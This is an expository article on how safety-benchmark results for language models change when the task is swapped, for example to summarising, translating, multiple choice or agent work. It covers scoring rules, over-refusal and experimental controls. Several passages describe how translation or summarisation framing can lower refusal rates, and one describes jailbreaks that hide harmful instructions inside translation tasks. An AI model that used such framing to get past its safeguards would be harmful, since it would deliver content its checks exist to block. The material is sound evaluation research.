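# Safety evaluation of language models under task shifts: how benchmark results change when the response task is replaced

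## What a safety benchmark measures and what a task shift changes

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how a language model handles harmful material. It consists of a set of inputs, mostly requests that a responsible model should not fulfil, and a rule for judging the model's responses. Developers cite the results when they release a model, outside auditors use them when advising on deployment, and regulators have begun to include such tests in risk assessments.

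Most benchmarks give the model a single task, usually answering the request. A task shift keeps the content of the test items but replaces the task, so the model must instead summarise the request, translate it, choose between ready-made replies, or act on it with software tools. Such tests are useful because people use the same models to answer questions, summarise documents and operate software, and a good result in one of these uses is evidence about the others only if the safe behaviour carries over.

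### The parts of a benchmark

Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), combines three components: a dataset of samples, a solver that produces an answer to each sample, and a scorer that evaluates the answer. A slightly finer division is more useful for task shifts.

- The items are the texts that carry the content, for example 200 harmful requests.
- The task instruction tells the model what to do with an item. Often nobody writes it down, because the item is itself a request and the model simply answers it.
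- The model answer is whatever the model produces, under settings such as a maximum length.
- The scorer is the rule, classifier, judge model or person that labels the answer safe or unsafe.
- The summary number condenses all the labels into one figure, such as a percentage.

A benchmark's summary number depends on its scorer as well as the model, though people tend to quote it as if it described the model alone. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran 13 open models on the prompts from five benchmarks and scored every answer with all five benchmarks' scorers. Because the scorers judged the same answers, any difference between them on one prompt set came from the scoring. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer labelled 97.4% of the answers unsafe. The unsafe rate for the same answers was about 45% with StrongREJECT's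 scorer, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful detail.

Swapping scorers also changed the unsafe rate more than swapping prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), although this held for only 8 of the 13 models and Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat it as suggestive. A score therefore depends on the whole combination of items, instruction, model, settings and scorer. A task shift deliberately changes the instruction and may unintentionally disrupt the scoring.

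### Four basic metrics

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The remaining answers are not necessarily harmful. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also counts an answer as safe if it disputes the assumption behind a question or gives general advice with a suitable disclaimer.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the scorer says the model fulfilled. Suppose that a model declines 60 of 100 harmful requests, fulfils 25 and meets the remaining 15 with vague or useless text. Its attack success rate is 25% and its refusal rate 60%; the two do not add up to 100%. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the rate for a harmful behaviour *y* as

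$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here the *x*ᵢ are *N* test prompts meant to draw out the behaviour, *f*_T(*x*ᵢ) is the model's answer, *T* tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and *c* is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The rate therefore depends on both the classifier and the answer length. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the phrase-matching classifiers of earlier work, the choice of *T* alone could change the rate by up to 30%, and they fixed *T* at 512. Researchers also measure "success" in different ways. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *The Scales of Justitia*, a survey of safety evaluation, that some researchers search the answer for stock phrases of refusal and others ask a second language model to judge, which makes their results hard to compare.

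The toxicity rate is the share of answers whose score for abusive or hateful language reaches a threshold. If 30 of 1,000 answers score 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, the rate is 3%. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) use a stricter variant. They generate 25 continuations of each prompt and check whether at least one reaches the threshold. A model with a 3% chance of a toxic answer on each independent try has a 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%, chance of producing at least one in 25 tries. Since the same behaviour can be reported as 3% or 53%, readers comparing toxicity results across papers have to check which measure each paper uses.

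Over-refusal is declining a request that is harmless or legitimate. A model that declines 4 of 50 harmless questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, has an over-refusal rate of 8%. Without this metric, a model that refused everything would look perfect, with a refusal rate of 100% and an attack success rate of zero. The choice of items affects this rate too. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite work in which the same model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across over-refusal benchmarks.

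### One request in five tasks

For example, an evaluator can present a request for a way into another person's email account to a model as any of the following tasks.

| Task | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | This is the original task | Nothing |
| Summary | The wording of the request | The request becomes material to work on. A good answer may add no information at all |
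| Translation | The wording of the request | A faithful answer repeats the whole request, and skill in the second language now matters |
| Multiple choice | The wording of the request | The evaluator writes the possible replies, and the model only picks one. With four options, guessing alone finds the safe one a quarter of the time |
| Agent action | The aim of the request | The model has tools and takes several steps. The harm lies in what it does, whatever it writes |

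Summarising and translating are transformation tasks, which rework text that the user supplies. Multiple choice is a discriminative task, in which the model chooses or judges and does not have to write anything harmful. Versions of a request are matched items if they differ only in the task. This is easy to achieve for a summary, because the evaluator can put a new instruction in front of the unchanged request. It is harder for multiple choice, because the options are new text, and hardest for agent work, which needs a mailbox, a browser and an account to break into.

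A task shift also changes how a refusal should be judged. If a model refuses to explain how to enter the account, the benchmark counts that as correct. Refusing to translate the same request for a content moderator who needs to know what it means looks more like over-refusal, but a scorer that only counts refusals would give both responses full marks.

### Changes that are not task shifts

A domain shift changes the subject matter of a request but not the task. For example, a request about an email account becomes one about a brokerage account, and the model still has to answer it. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of shift on the same five models. For the task shift, the researchers replaced the original task with summarising and left the items unchanged. For the domain shift, they had GPT-4o rewrite the items into finance,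 sports, social media and chemical engineering, then had Claude 3 Haiku rate how well the rewrites preserved the harmful items. Average ratings for overall quality ranged from 3.54 to 4.54 out of 5. This check was necessary because rewriting can make an item more or less harmful, a risk that does not arise when the item stays the same.

Rewording a request is a smaller change than a task shift. It keeps the subject and the task and alters only the phrasing, for instance by making the request more polite.

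A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a model's safeguards, and the attacker can try many versions and keep whichever works. In a task shift, the evaluator chooses an ordinary task in advance and applies it to every item, preferably with harmless items among them. The boundary between the two is not sharp. Liu and colleagues describe a benchmark called Latent Jailbreak that disguises harmful instructions by embedding them in translation tasks. It seems reasonable to classify a task by its purpose and how it was selected, so a translation task that an evaluator picked because it defeats refusals is a jailbreak, even if the same instruction would be innocent elsewhere.

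A scaffold is the program around a model that splits up work, calls tools or combines several model calls. It can change while the user's task stays the same, for example when three calls draft, check and revise the answer to one question. Inspect allows this because its solver can be a single model call or a full agent. Agent tests usually change the scaffold and the task together, so either could cause a drop in refusals.

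### Most benchmarks use one format

Convenience explains part of the reliance on single formats. Wang and colleagues collected only instructions that a model should decline because people and programs can recognise an abstention fairly easily. *SafetyBench* (2023) uses multiple-choice questions so that scoring is automatic, cheaper and less prone to error. Gugg and colleagues list 23 popular benchmarks with the task each one sets, which fall into these groups:

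| Task | Number | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, often together with answering questions | 11 | AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer, HarmBench, HarmfulQ, JailbreakBench, MaliciousInstruct, SALAD-Bench, SimpleSafetyTests, SORRY-Bench, StrongREJECT, XSTest |
| Answering questions, including multiple choice | 4 | BBQ, BeHonest, SafetyBench, TruthfulQA |
| Completing or generating text | 4 | BOLD, CrowS-Pairs, RealToxicityPrompts, ToxiGen |
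| Classifying text | 2 | HateXplain, ToxicChat |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to, or testing associations | 2 | WinoBias, StereoSet |
| Summarising, translating or acting as an agent | 0 | None |

Fifteen of the 23 benchmarks test responses to a question or an instruction, and none tests summarisation. This grouping slightly simplifies some benchmarks. ToxiGen also has a classification task, and SALAD-Bench includes multiple-choice prompts, according to Liu and colleagues. The list omits *SG-Bench* (2024), which tested 13 models on both generation and discrimination tasks to see whether safety generalises. A much larger review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), found similarly narrow testing across 210 safety benchmarks: 68% rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges, 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, and 89% use fixed data.

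Gugg and colleagues ran their own tests on four benchmarks, which recur throughout the research on task shifts.

- HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours: 200 plain requests, 100 requests that refer to an accompanying text, 100 requests for copyrighted material and 110 that come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues built it to compare automated attacks and defences, and its main metric is the attack success rate.
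- Do-Not-Answer contains 939 instructions that a responsible model should not follow, spread over five areas of risk. Wang and colleagues labelled the answers of six models by hand and trained small classifiers on the labels to take over the scoring.
- ToxiGen contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign, which Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, generated with the language model GPT-3. They wanted better training data for toxicity classifiers, and 98.2% of the statements contain no slurs or swearwords, which makes the toxic ones hard to detect.
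- RealToxicityPrompts contains 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, which the model has to continue. Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores the continuations.

The name "HarmBench" covers more than one test. According to AIMS's *HarmBench* page, part of a Stanford collection of benchmark data, the original evaluation wraps the requests in attacks and judges the answers with a classifier based on Llama 2. The version in Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues' *HELM Safety*, a public leaderboard at Stanford, presents the requests directly and uses a different scorer. Even the leaderboard version combines several behaviours in a single score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used results from 81 models to test whether one tendency to refuse could predict which items a model would pass. A statistical model with separate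 tendencies for plain, contextual and copyright requests predicted held-out results better (an error of 0.258, against 0.322 for the best single-tendency model). Two language models with equal HarmBench scores may therefore refuse different things, and a task shift may affect them differently.

RealToxicityPrompts results are hard to compare over time because the benchmark's scorer, Perspective, has changed. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the original prompts with Perspective in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. Anyone who runs a task shift on this benchmark after that will need a new scorer, and will have to rescore the original task with it before comparing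 the two tasks.

On Do-Not-Answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a refusal rate of 92% when it answered directly and 37.5% when Gugg and colleagues had it summarise the same instructions. The model's safeguards may have failed once the harmful text arrived as material to process. The drop may also be a measurement error, if the summaries were harmless restatements that a classifier trained on direct answers mistook for compliance.

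## Deciding what counts as a safe answer in the new task

GPT-3.5 Turbo's lower refusal rate on summaries is a loss of safety only if the model should have refused to summarise. Do-Not-Answer's scoring rewards refusal, but it was not designed for summaries. An evaluator therefore has to decide which answers are acceptable in the new task before running it. An evaluator who decides afterwards can pick the rule that gives the result they prefer.

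### The dispute over reworking harmful text

Gugg and colleagues hold that a well-aligned model must not reproduce or reinforce harmful content, whether the input is a long document or a short malicious prompt. They are concerned about deployed software, such as customer support bots and agents that summarise chat histories. If a model repeats abuse in a summary, the abuse may reach someone who never saw the original.

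OpenAI takes nearly the opposite position in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). The 27 October 2025 version says a model should comply with limited requests to transform or analyse text the user has supplied, even if it would have to refuse to write that text itself. The permitted tasks include translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying and correcting grammar. OpenAI argues that someone who already has a text gains little from a reworked version, especially when simpler software could do the same job, and that content moderators and data annotators have good reasons to ask. In one example, a user asks for a German translation of a question about whether cannabis is legal and where to get it. OpenAI labels the translation as the correct response and a refusal as a violation.

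The permission has several limits:

- The user must supply the text itself. A link or a title is not enough.
- The model may not add disallowed content, fill in missing parts or correct instructions meant for a harmful activity.
- Sexual content involving minors remains prohibited in every task, including translation and summary.
- The permission covers information only. A model may not carry out a prohibited action because the user describes it as a translation.

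Answering a harmful request in another language does not count as translation either, because OpenAI treats disallowed content the same way whether it is in plain English, a foreign language or a cipher. OpenAI lists its rule on hateful content under sensitive content, so the permission appears to cover hateful text. OpenAI is stricter when the model supplies the hateful text itself. For example, if a user asks for an example of extremist propaganda, the model may quote one only with critical framing.

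According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes list no change to the rule on transformations, but both revisions included small edits that OpenAI did not itemise. Anyone who scores answers against the rule should state which version they used.

Both positions have weak points. Gugg and colleagues told the models to capture the core intent of each input and omit nothing. A model cannot do that with a hateful statement without reproducing it, so only a refusal would satisfy their standard. OpenAI's argument works best when the only reader is the person who supplied the text. It is less convincing when software forwards the result to other people, or when the source is long and technical, because a good summary could turn scattered details into a usable procedure.

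The disagreement is partly about the kind of harm. Restating dangerous information to someone who already has it changes little, but repeating a text that demeans people can do some of the same damage each time it reaches a new reader.

### Judging the answer and not only the request

Scoring a model by its refusals assumes that the request determines the right response. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* why this assumption is fragile even without a task shift. They gave OpenAI's o3 two versions of a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, both asking for the same information. The model answered the neutrally worded version in full and refused the more suspicious one.

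OpenAI had trained o3 to decide between complying and refusing. For GPT-5 it switched to safe completions, a method that rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety policy. During training, each answer receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A seriously unsafe answer has *s* = 0 and scores 0, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but has a low *h*, so it scores low. A harmless overview with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6 would score 0.6. A refusal can also score well if it includes an explanation and useful alternatives.

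For requests related to wrongdoing, Yuan and colleagues consider an answer unsafe if it provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step procedures and troubleshooting can do this, while a general overview usually does not.

The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones. Those models differ in many other ways, so a better test of the method is a second comparison between two models with the same architecture and the same amount of safety training, one trained to refuse and the other on safe completions. They were about equally safe on malicious prompts, although the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on the subset about illicit activity. Its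 safe answers to malicious prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it replaced flat refusals with warnings, alternatives and permissible information. Scoring that counts only refusals as safe could record that change as a loss of safety.

This approach suits task shifts better than counting refusals, because an evaluator can ask what an answer gives its reader, whether the answer is a reply, a summary or a translation. Two problems remain. The "meaningful facilitation" criterion does not help evaluators judge hateful text, which can do harm without making any act easier. Yuan and colleagues also require a refusal when the user states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Once an item becomes material to summarise, a sentence such as "I want to hurt someone" may express the intent of the text's author rather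 than the user's, so the scoring rule has to specify how to read it.

### Four questions for writing the rule

An evaluator can turn these considerations into a rule by asking the same four questions about every answer.

- Does it add usable capability? The comparison is with the input. New steps, quantities or corrections count against the answer, as does a summary that organises scattered material into a working method.
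- Does it repeat abuse? The rule should distinguish between copying a slur and reporting that the author used one.
- Does it endorse the abuse? An answer does this if it presents a hateful claim as true or argues for it. "The author claims" and similar attributions usually avoid the problem.
- Does it withhold legitimate help? A refusal may do so, and so may a summary too vague for a moderator to tell what the original contained.

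In every task discussed here, an answer is at fault if it makes the reader more capable of causing harm or endorses harmful content. Cases are harder to judge when a model can only help by repeating something abusive. It seems best to decide these cases by who will read the output. A moderator needs to know exactly what a post contains, but a summary on a public page can usually leave out the insults.

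### One hateful statement in four tasks

Suppose someone posts on social media that the members of an ethnic minority are born criminals and urges landlords to turn them away. An evaluator is testing a model for use by content moderators and labels the model's answers as follows.

| Task | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Reports that the author calls the minority criminal by nature and wants landlords to exclude it | States the accusation as fact, adds another one, or describes the post as a comment on housing | Unacceptable |
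| Translation | Keeps the meaning and the degree of hostility | Adds insults or arguments, or makes the post sound milder than it is | Unacceptable |
| Classification | Labels the post hateful and gives a brief reason | Labels it harmless, or labels it hateful and then defends the accusation | Unacceptable |
| Continuation | Breaks off, or goes on in a way that rejects the accusation | Writes more accusations in the author's voice | Acceptable |

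Both sides of the dispute could accept the last two rows. A model can classify the post without repeating it, so there is little reason to refuse. Continuing the post means writing new hateful text, which OpenAI's permission does not cover.

Refusal would become an acceptable answer in the first two rows under Gugg and colleagues' standard. As a compromise, the model can attribute the accusation in its summary and leave out the most offensive wording, but a translation without the abuse would mislead the moderator. If the evaluator forbids any repetition of the abuse, refusal is the only acceptable answer to the translation task, and the evaluator cannot use that task to test whether the model handles hateful text responsibly.

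### Harmless items need the same shift

The safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the share of harmless requests that the model answers, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. One of the index's five components is a version of OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures over-refusal. XSTest, an older benchmark, also measures this. Both include harmless requests that look harmful, for instance because they contain a violent verb.

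Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response depends on judgement. A task shift makes such judgement harder to avoid, because translating or classifying even a plainly harmful request can have a legitimate use.

In XSTest, the model responds directly to questions and instructions, so a good result does not show that it will also summarise or translate the harmless ones. To test this, the evaluator has to apply the new task to the harmless items as well. These items are also useful because both sides of the dispute over harmful text can agree that a model should summarise, translate and classify a harmless question.

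Gugg and colleagues applied the task shift to some harmless items as well as harmful ones. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised ToxiGen's hateful statements, the share of answers that the classifier labelled toxic rose from 1.5% to 29.0%. For neutral statements, it rose from 0% to 0.9%. The summary format alone therefore explains little of the increase for hateful statements, which probably reflects the hateful content that the model carried over into its summaries.

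A low toxicity rate on harmless items does not show whether a model over-refuses, because a model that declined to summarise any of the neutral statements could also score 0%. The evaluator needs to count how many harmless items the model summarised. The evaluator should also add some legitimate requests involving harmful text, such as a moderator's request for a translation, because a model might handle every harmless item well and still refuse all of these requests.

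### Opposite verdicts on the same answers

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking of models. The table below applies two rules to Gugg and colleagues' refusal rates for summaries of the Do-Not-Answer instructions. The first counts a refusal as correct, as the benchmark does, and the second counts a faithful summary as correct, in line with OpenAI's position. For simplicity, the scoring treats the classifier's refusal labels as accurate and every other answer as a plain summary with nothing harmful added.

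| Model | Correct if the model should refuse | Correct if the model should summarise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat | 65.5% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 55.3% | 44.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 41.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Although the models' answers are the same in both columns, Llama 2 is the best of the five under the first rule and the worst under the second, while GPT-3.5 Turbo goes from last to first.

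The second rule seems more reasonable for these items. Most are questions or requests, and summarising what someone asked doesn't help the reader do it. Refusal is easier to justify for ToxiGen, where the statement itself is abusive and a summary may repeat the abuse. An evaluator who uses both benchmarks may need a different rule for each, even though the summarising instruction is the same.

HarmBench uses another standard, the attack success rate. By that measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo became safer when it summarised, as the rate fell from 39% to 25%. If evaluators separately count refusals, plain restatements, and answers that add or endorse something harmful, readers can apply their own rule for what counts as safe to the same results.

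## Building matched items and controls

After setting the scoring rule, the evaluator chooses the new task, writes the instruction in several ways, converts the items, checks that the request in each is unchanged, adds controls, and finalizes the design before collecting any answers. A mistake at any step can look like a change in safety.

### Choosing tasks and wording instructions

The replacement task should be something people actually ask models to do. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of conversations and found that writing was the most common work-related use. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those, or roughly a quarter of all work-related messages, involved editing, critiquing or summarising existing text.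 David Deming, a co-author, gave the Harvard Gazette (2025) examples such as summarising documents, shortening a draft and translating a text into Farsi.

These figures support using summarising and translating as replacement tasks, but they cover one consumer product and end in mid-2025. An evaluator testing a model for a particular company's software would do better to look at how that software's users behave. Multiple choice needs a different justification, since few people send a chatbot a list of options. *SG-Bench* justifies it on the grounds that an agent may draft several answers and pick the best. It justifies a separate task, labelling a reply safe or unsafe, by pointing to content moderation, where a system has to judge answers a model has already written.

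The evaluator then writes the instruction, preferably in several versions. Gugg and colleagues used a single summarising prompt, which included an instruction not to execute the input. A model that follows that instruction will not fulfil a harmful request, so the wording may explain some of the fall in HarmBench's attack success rate. Because they used only one version of the prompt, we can't tell how much of the fall is due to its wording.

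Three or four ordinary wordings of the task would help, such as "Summarise this text" and "In one sentence, what does the author want?" The evaluator should apply each wording to every item and report the results for each wording separately, including any that look odd.

The wordings also have to mean the same thing. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) measured how often models stick with a normally safe action after a new fact has made it harmful. The average for seven models was 25.0%. It fell to 22.5% when a added clause described the new fact as verified, and rose to 44.4% when the clause described it as unverified. With the "unverified" clause, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 17.2% to 78.1%. Calling a fact unverified gives a model a good reason to ignore it, so that clause changes the problem. The "verified" clause only states what the test already assumed, so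 its effect of about 2.5 points is a better guide to how much rewording alone can change results.

### Turning open questions into multiple choice

For a summary or translation, the evaluator only has to add the instruction and mark where the item begins and ends. For multiple choice, each request also needs at least one safe and one unsafe reply.

Language models can write both the safe and unsafe options. *SG-Bench* used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the refusals and an older model to write the harmful answers by continuing a handwritten first sentence. *Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) obtained unsafe replies through jailbreaks and checked all the options by hand. The unsafe option doesn't need to contain working instructions, because a reply that agrees to help and describes the general approach usually makes the choice clear.

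When a test item pairs a refusal with a harmful reply, the two options often differ in more than safety. The refusal is often short and apologetic, while the harmful reply is longer and starts with cheerful agreement. A model might pick the refusal because of its familiar style, or the harmful reply because of its detail. Making the options similar in length and tone reduces this problem. Including safe replies that offer legitimate help also keeps the test from measuring only a preference for refusals.

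The order of the options matters too, because a model may favour one position. With two options, the evaluator can ask each question in both orders and count it as passed only if the model picks the safe reply both times, as Wang, Teng and colleagues did. A model that always picks the first option then scores 0% instead of 50%, and random guessing scores 25%.

However, this rule makes the multiple-choice test harder. A model with an independent 90% chance of choosing safely each time would pass only 81% of the questions. If the evaluator asks the open version once, some of the difference between the formats will come from the stricter rule. The evaluator can avoid this by requiring two safe answers to the open question as well, or by reporting the result for each order separately. With four options, four rotations put every option in every position once, and the answer key has to change with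 each rotation.

### Turning multiple choice into open questions

Conversion in the other direction fails if the question makes no sense without its options. *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (2024), *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) and *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) describe similar screening rules. The main warning signs are:

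- The question mentions the options, as in "which of the following" or "all except".
- It asks for the best option, which depends on the alternatives.
- An option refers to other options, as in "all of the above" or "A and B".

Questions written as unfinished sentences are another problem. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) describes a simple filter that searches for telltale phrases and drops any question that does not end in a full stop or question mark. It reduced MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, from 12,032 items to 7,130, and probably removed some convertible questions. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to sort 4,958 questions into "yes", "no" and "maybe", which lets a person review the borderline cases. Whichever filter the evaluator uses, both formats should contain only the surviving items, because otherwise the set of questions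 changes along with the task.

Rewriting can save some items. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial knowledge, requires the open-ended question to call for the same reasoning as the original, make sense on its own and give no hint of the answer. If several options were correct, the new question must state how many points the answer should contain. These rules would suit safety tests as well.

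For example, a multiple-choice item might read, "Which of the following is the best reply to a colleague who wants to see another employee's medical file?" The open version could be, "A colleague asks you for another employee's medical file. What do you reply?"

A few bad conversions can distort the results of a small test. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared multiple-choice and open versions of 220 items, including 50 from MMLU, an academic knowledge test. When models answered directly, their MMLU accuracy was 8.8 percentage points higher with multiple choice. Three of the 50 open MMLU questions still referred to the missing options, and excluding them reduced the gap by almost a third, to 6.0 points.

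### Checking that the items still match

A converted item may be more or less harmful than the original. Reviewers should compare the two versions on intent (whether the user is trying to do the same thing) and severity (whether a helpful answer would cause as much harm). The versions can match on one but not the other. For instance, a request to steal from a shop and a request to empty a pension fund both involve theft, but the second could do far more damage.

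If there are too many items to check them all by hand, people can review a sample. Choi and Kwon used a language model to write the new facts for their 351 safety scenarios, then had two annotators independently check 88 of them. Both found every new fact plausible, and they agreed in 84 cases on whether it changed the best answer. After adjudication, 83 of the 88 scenarios passed. Excluding the other five changed each model's result by less than 0.3 points.

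### Changing the subject instead of the task

Gugg and colleagues relied on a model for this check in their domain-shift experiment, unlike in their summarising test. GPT-4o rewrote the items for the four new subject areas, with instructions to preserve any malicious intent. Claude 3 Haiku then rated the quality of the rewrites, and its average ratings were lowest for ToxiGen in chemical engineering and highest for HarmBench in social media. These averages do not show how many items became milder, and the researchers did not check the harmless items.

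On Do-Not-Answer, changing the subject had little effect on refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused between 86.8% and 92.6% of the rewritten instructions, close to its original rate and far above its rate for summaries.

The other benchmarks were less stable. On the toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the share of continuations labelled toxic fell in every domain. Averaged over the five models, it went from 3.7% to 2.2% in social media and 0.5% in chemical engineering, with the other two domains in between. On HarmBench, the effect depended heavily on the model, as these attack success rates show:

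| Model | Original | Finance | Sports | Social media | Chemical engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 3.5% | 0.0% | 13.6% | 2.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.0% | 7.5% | 50.0% | 31.0% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89.0% | 15.2% | 71.7% | 70.0% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 17.5% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 9.5% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat | 31.5% | 29.5% | 32.0% | 15.0% | 40.5% |

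It is unclear whether the models or the classifiers behaved differently. Gugg and colleagues suspect the classifiers and suggest that Perspective misses toxicity in specialised vocabulary. But GPT-4o may have softened the prompts, or the models may have written milder text about chemical engineering. If the HarmBench classifier had simply missed financial harm, the rate would probably have fallen for every model. Mistral's rate fell by 74 points in finance while Qwen2's rose slightly, so the models' answers probably changed as well.

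Human labels could help settle whether the drop comes from the answers or the classifier. If reviewers who cannot see the classifier's labels also find fewer harmful answers after the rewrite, the answers have changed. If they find as many as before, the classifier is the likely cause. The reviewers would also have to compare the prompts, because milder answers may only reflect milder requests.

The rates of toxic labels for neutral ToxiGen statements in finance and chemical engineering fall from at most 0.3% to zero in Gugg and colleagues' own figures, but Gugg and colleagues incorrectly describe an increase.

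Even a task shift that leaves the items unchanged can cause the classifier to make errors, and the new format may cause difficulties unrelated to safety.

### Four controls

Harmless items show whether the new format by itself causes refusals or unsafe labels. They should resemble the harmful items in topic, structure and length. For example, a request to break into someone else's email account pairs well with a request to recover one's own. If refusals rise equally for both, the model may be reacting to the format or the topic, so the result is weak evidence of better safety.

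Capability items have correct answers and no safety content, and they test whether the model can do the new task. A model that struggles with multiple choice may pick unsafe options by mistake. Wang, Teng and colleagues used 100 science questions as this kind of control. Gringras used the 50 MMLU questions and ten factual questions about AI. The models did better on MMLU with multiple choice, but got higher safety scores with open questions on all three safety benchmarks. A general difficulty with multiple choice therefore cannot explain their lower safety scores in that format. The difference in scoring might explain them, since Gringras matched multiple-choice answers to a key and used a judge model for open answers.

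A capability control also has to be large enough to rule out a substantial format effect. On the ten factual questions, accuracy was 1 point lower in the open format, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to 15 points higher, which is too wide to rule one out.

The third control is the text with no instruction. *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023) included it to separate a model's reaction to a document from its performance of a task. If a model refuses the bare text as often as it refuses to summarise it, the instruction has probably made little difference. This control works for documents and statements but adds nothing when the item is a request, because a request without a further instruction is the original task.

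Fu and colleagues found that models blocked summaries of short harmful documents more often than summaries of long ones. An evaluator who compares short questions with long documents could therefore mistake a length effect for a task effect. The best way to separate the two is to run short and long versions of the same content through both tasks. Padding the text with harmless sentences is easy but dilutes the harmful material, so the longer version should spread the same content more evenly without adding usable detail.

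Evaluators can also match lengths after collecting the data. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares languages by how much useful content models lose through safety training, and its judge might favour longer answers. Restricting the analysis to pairs of answers with similar lengths kept 66% of the pairs and shrank the difference between languages by roughly 30%. The same method works for matching inputs, though this analysis matched outputs.

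### How much a matched comparison changes the result

Choi and Kwon show what closer matching can add. They changed the facts of a scenario rather than the task, so theirs is not a task-shift experiment, but they also had to find a fair comparison for safety items.

In one of their scenarios, a process is writing heavily to a company's file server. At first this looks like a scheduled backup job, and the cautious choice is to wait. Then a monitor shows that the process is encrypting thousands of files, which makes waiting harmful. Choi and Kwon call it brittle safety when a model chooses the safe action at first and sticks with it after such a change. Their measure is the brittle safety rate:

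$$\mathrm{BSR} = P\big(M(s,c_{\text{flip}})=a_{\text{target}} \mid M(s,c_{\text{nom}})=a_{\text{target}}\big)$$

Here *M*(*s*, *c*) is the action the model selects in scenario *s* with facts *c*. The original facts are *c*_nom, the changed facts are *c*_flip, and *a*_target is the correct action under the original facts. The rate counts only scenarios the model first got right, so if it gets 90 of 100 right and keeps the old answer in 27 of those 90 after the change, its rate is 30%.

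Across 12 models, the average rate was 32.4% on safety dilemmas from the PacifAIst benchmark and 15.1% on questions from two commonsense benchmarks. Every model had a higher rate on the safety items, by between 0.8 percentage points (Qwen3 32B) and 55.8 (Llama 3.1 8B).

But the benchmarks differ in more than safety content. The safety questions have four options, and the commonsense questions have three or five. The researchers also required the new facts in the commonsense questions to point unambiguously to one answer, but allowed ethically complex cases in the safety set. Choi and Kwon argue that this makes the gap more convincing, because the commonsense changes should have been easier to follow. It seems to make the gap less convincing, because easier changes would lower the commonsense rate and widen the gap.

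The researchers therefore built 73 pairs of safety and non-safety scenarios, matched on template, number of options and answer positions, and similar in length. They tested four models and counted a pair only when the model got both original answers right. The models stuck with the old answer 11.9 percentage points more often in the safety scenarios (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 17.4). On the unmatched benchmarks, the same four models had an average gap of about 14 points, so matching seems to have removed only a small part of the gap.

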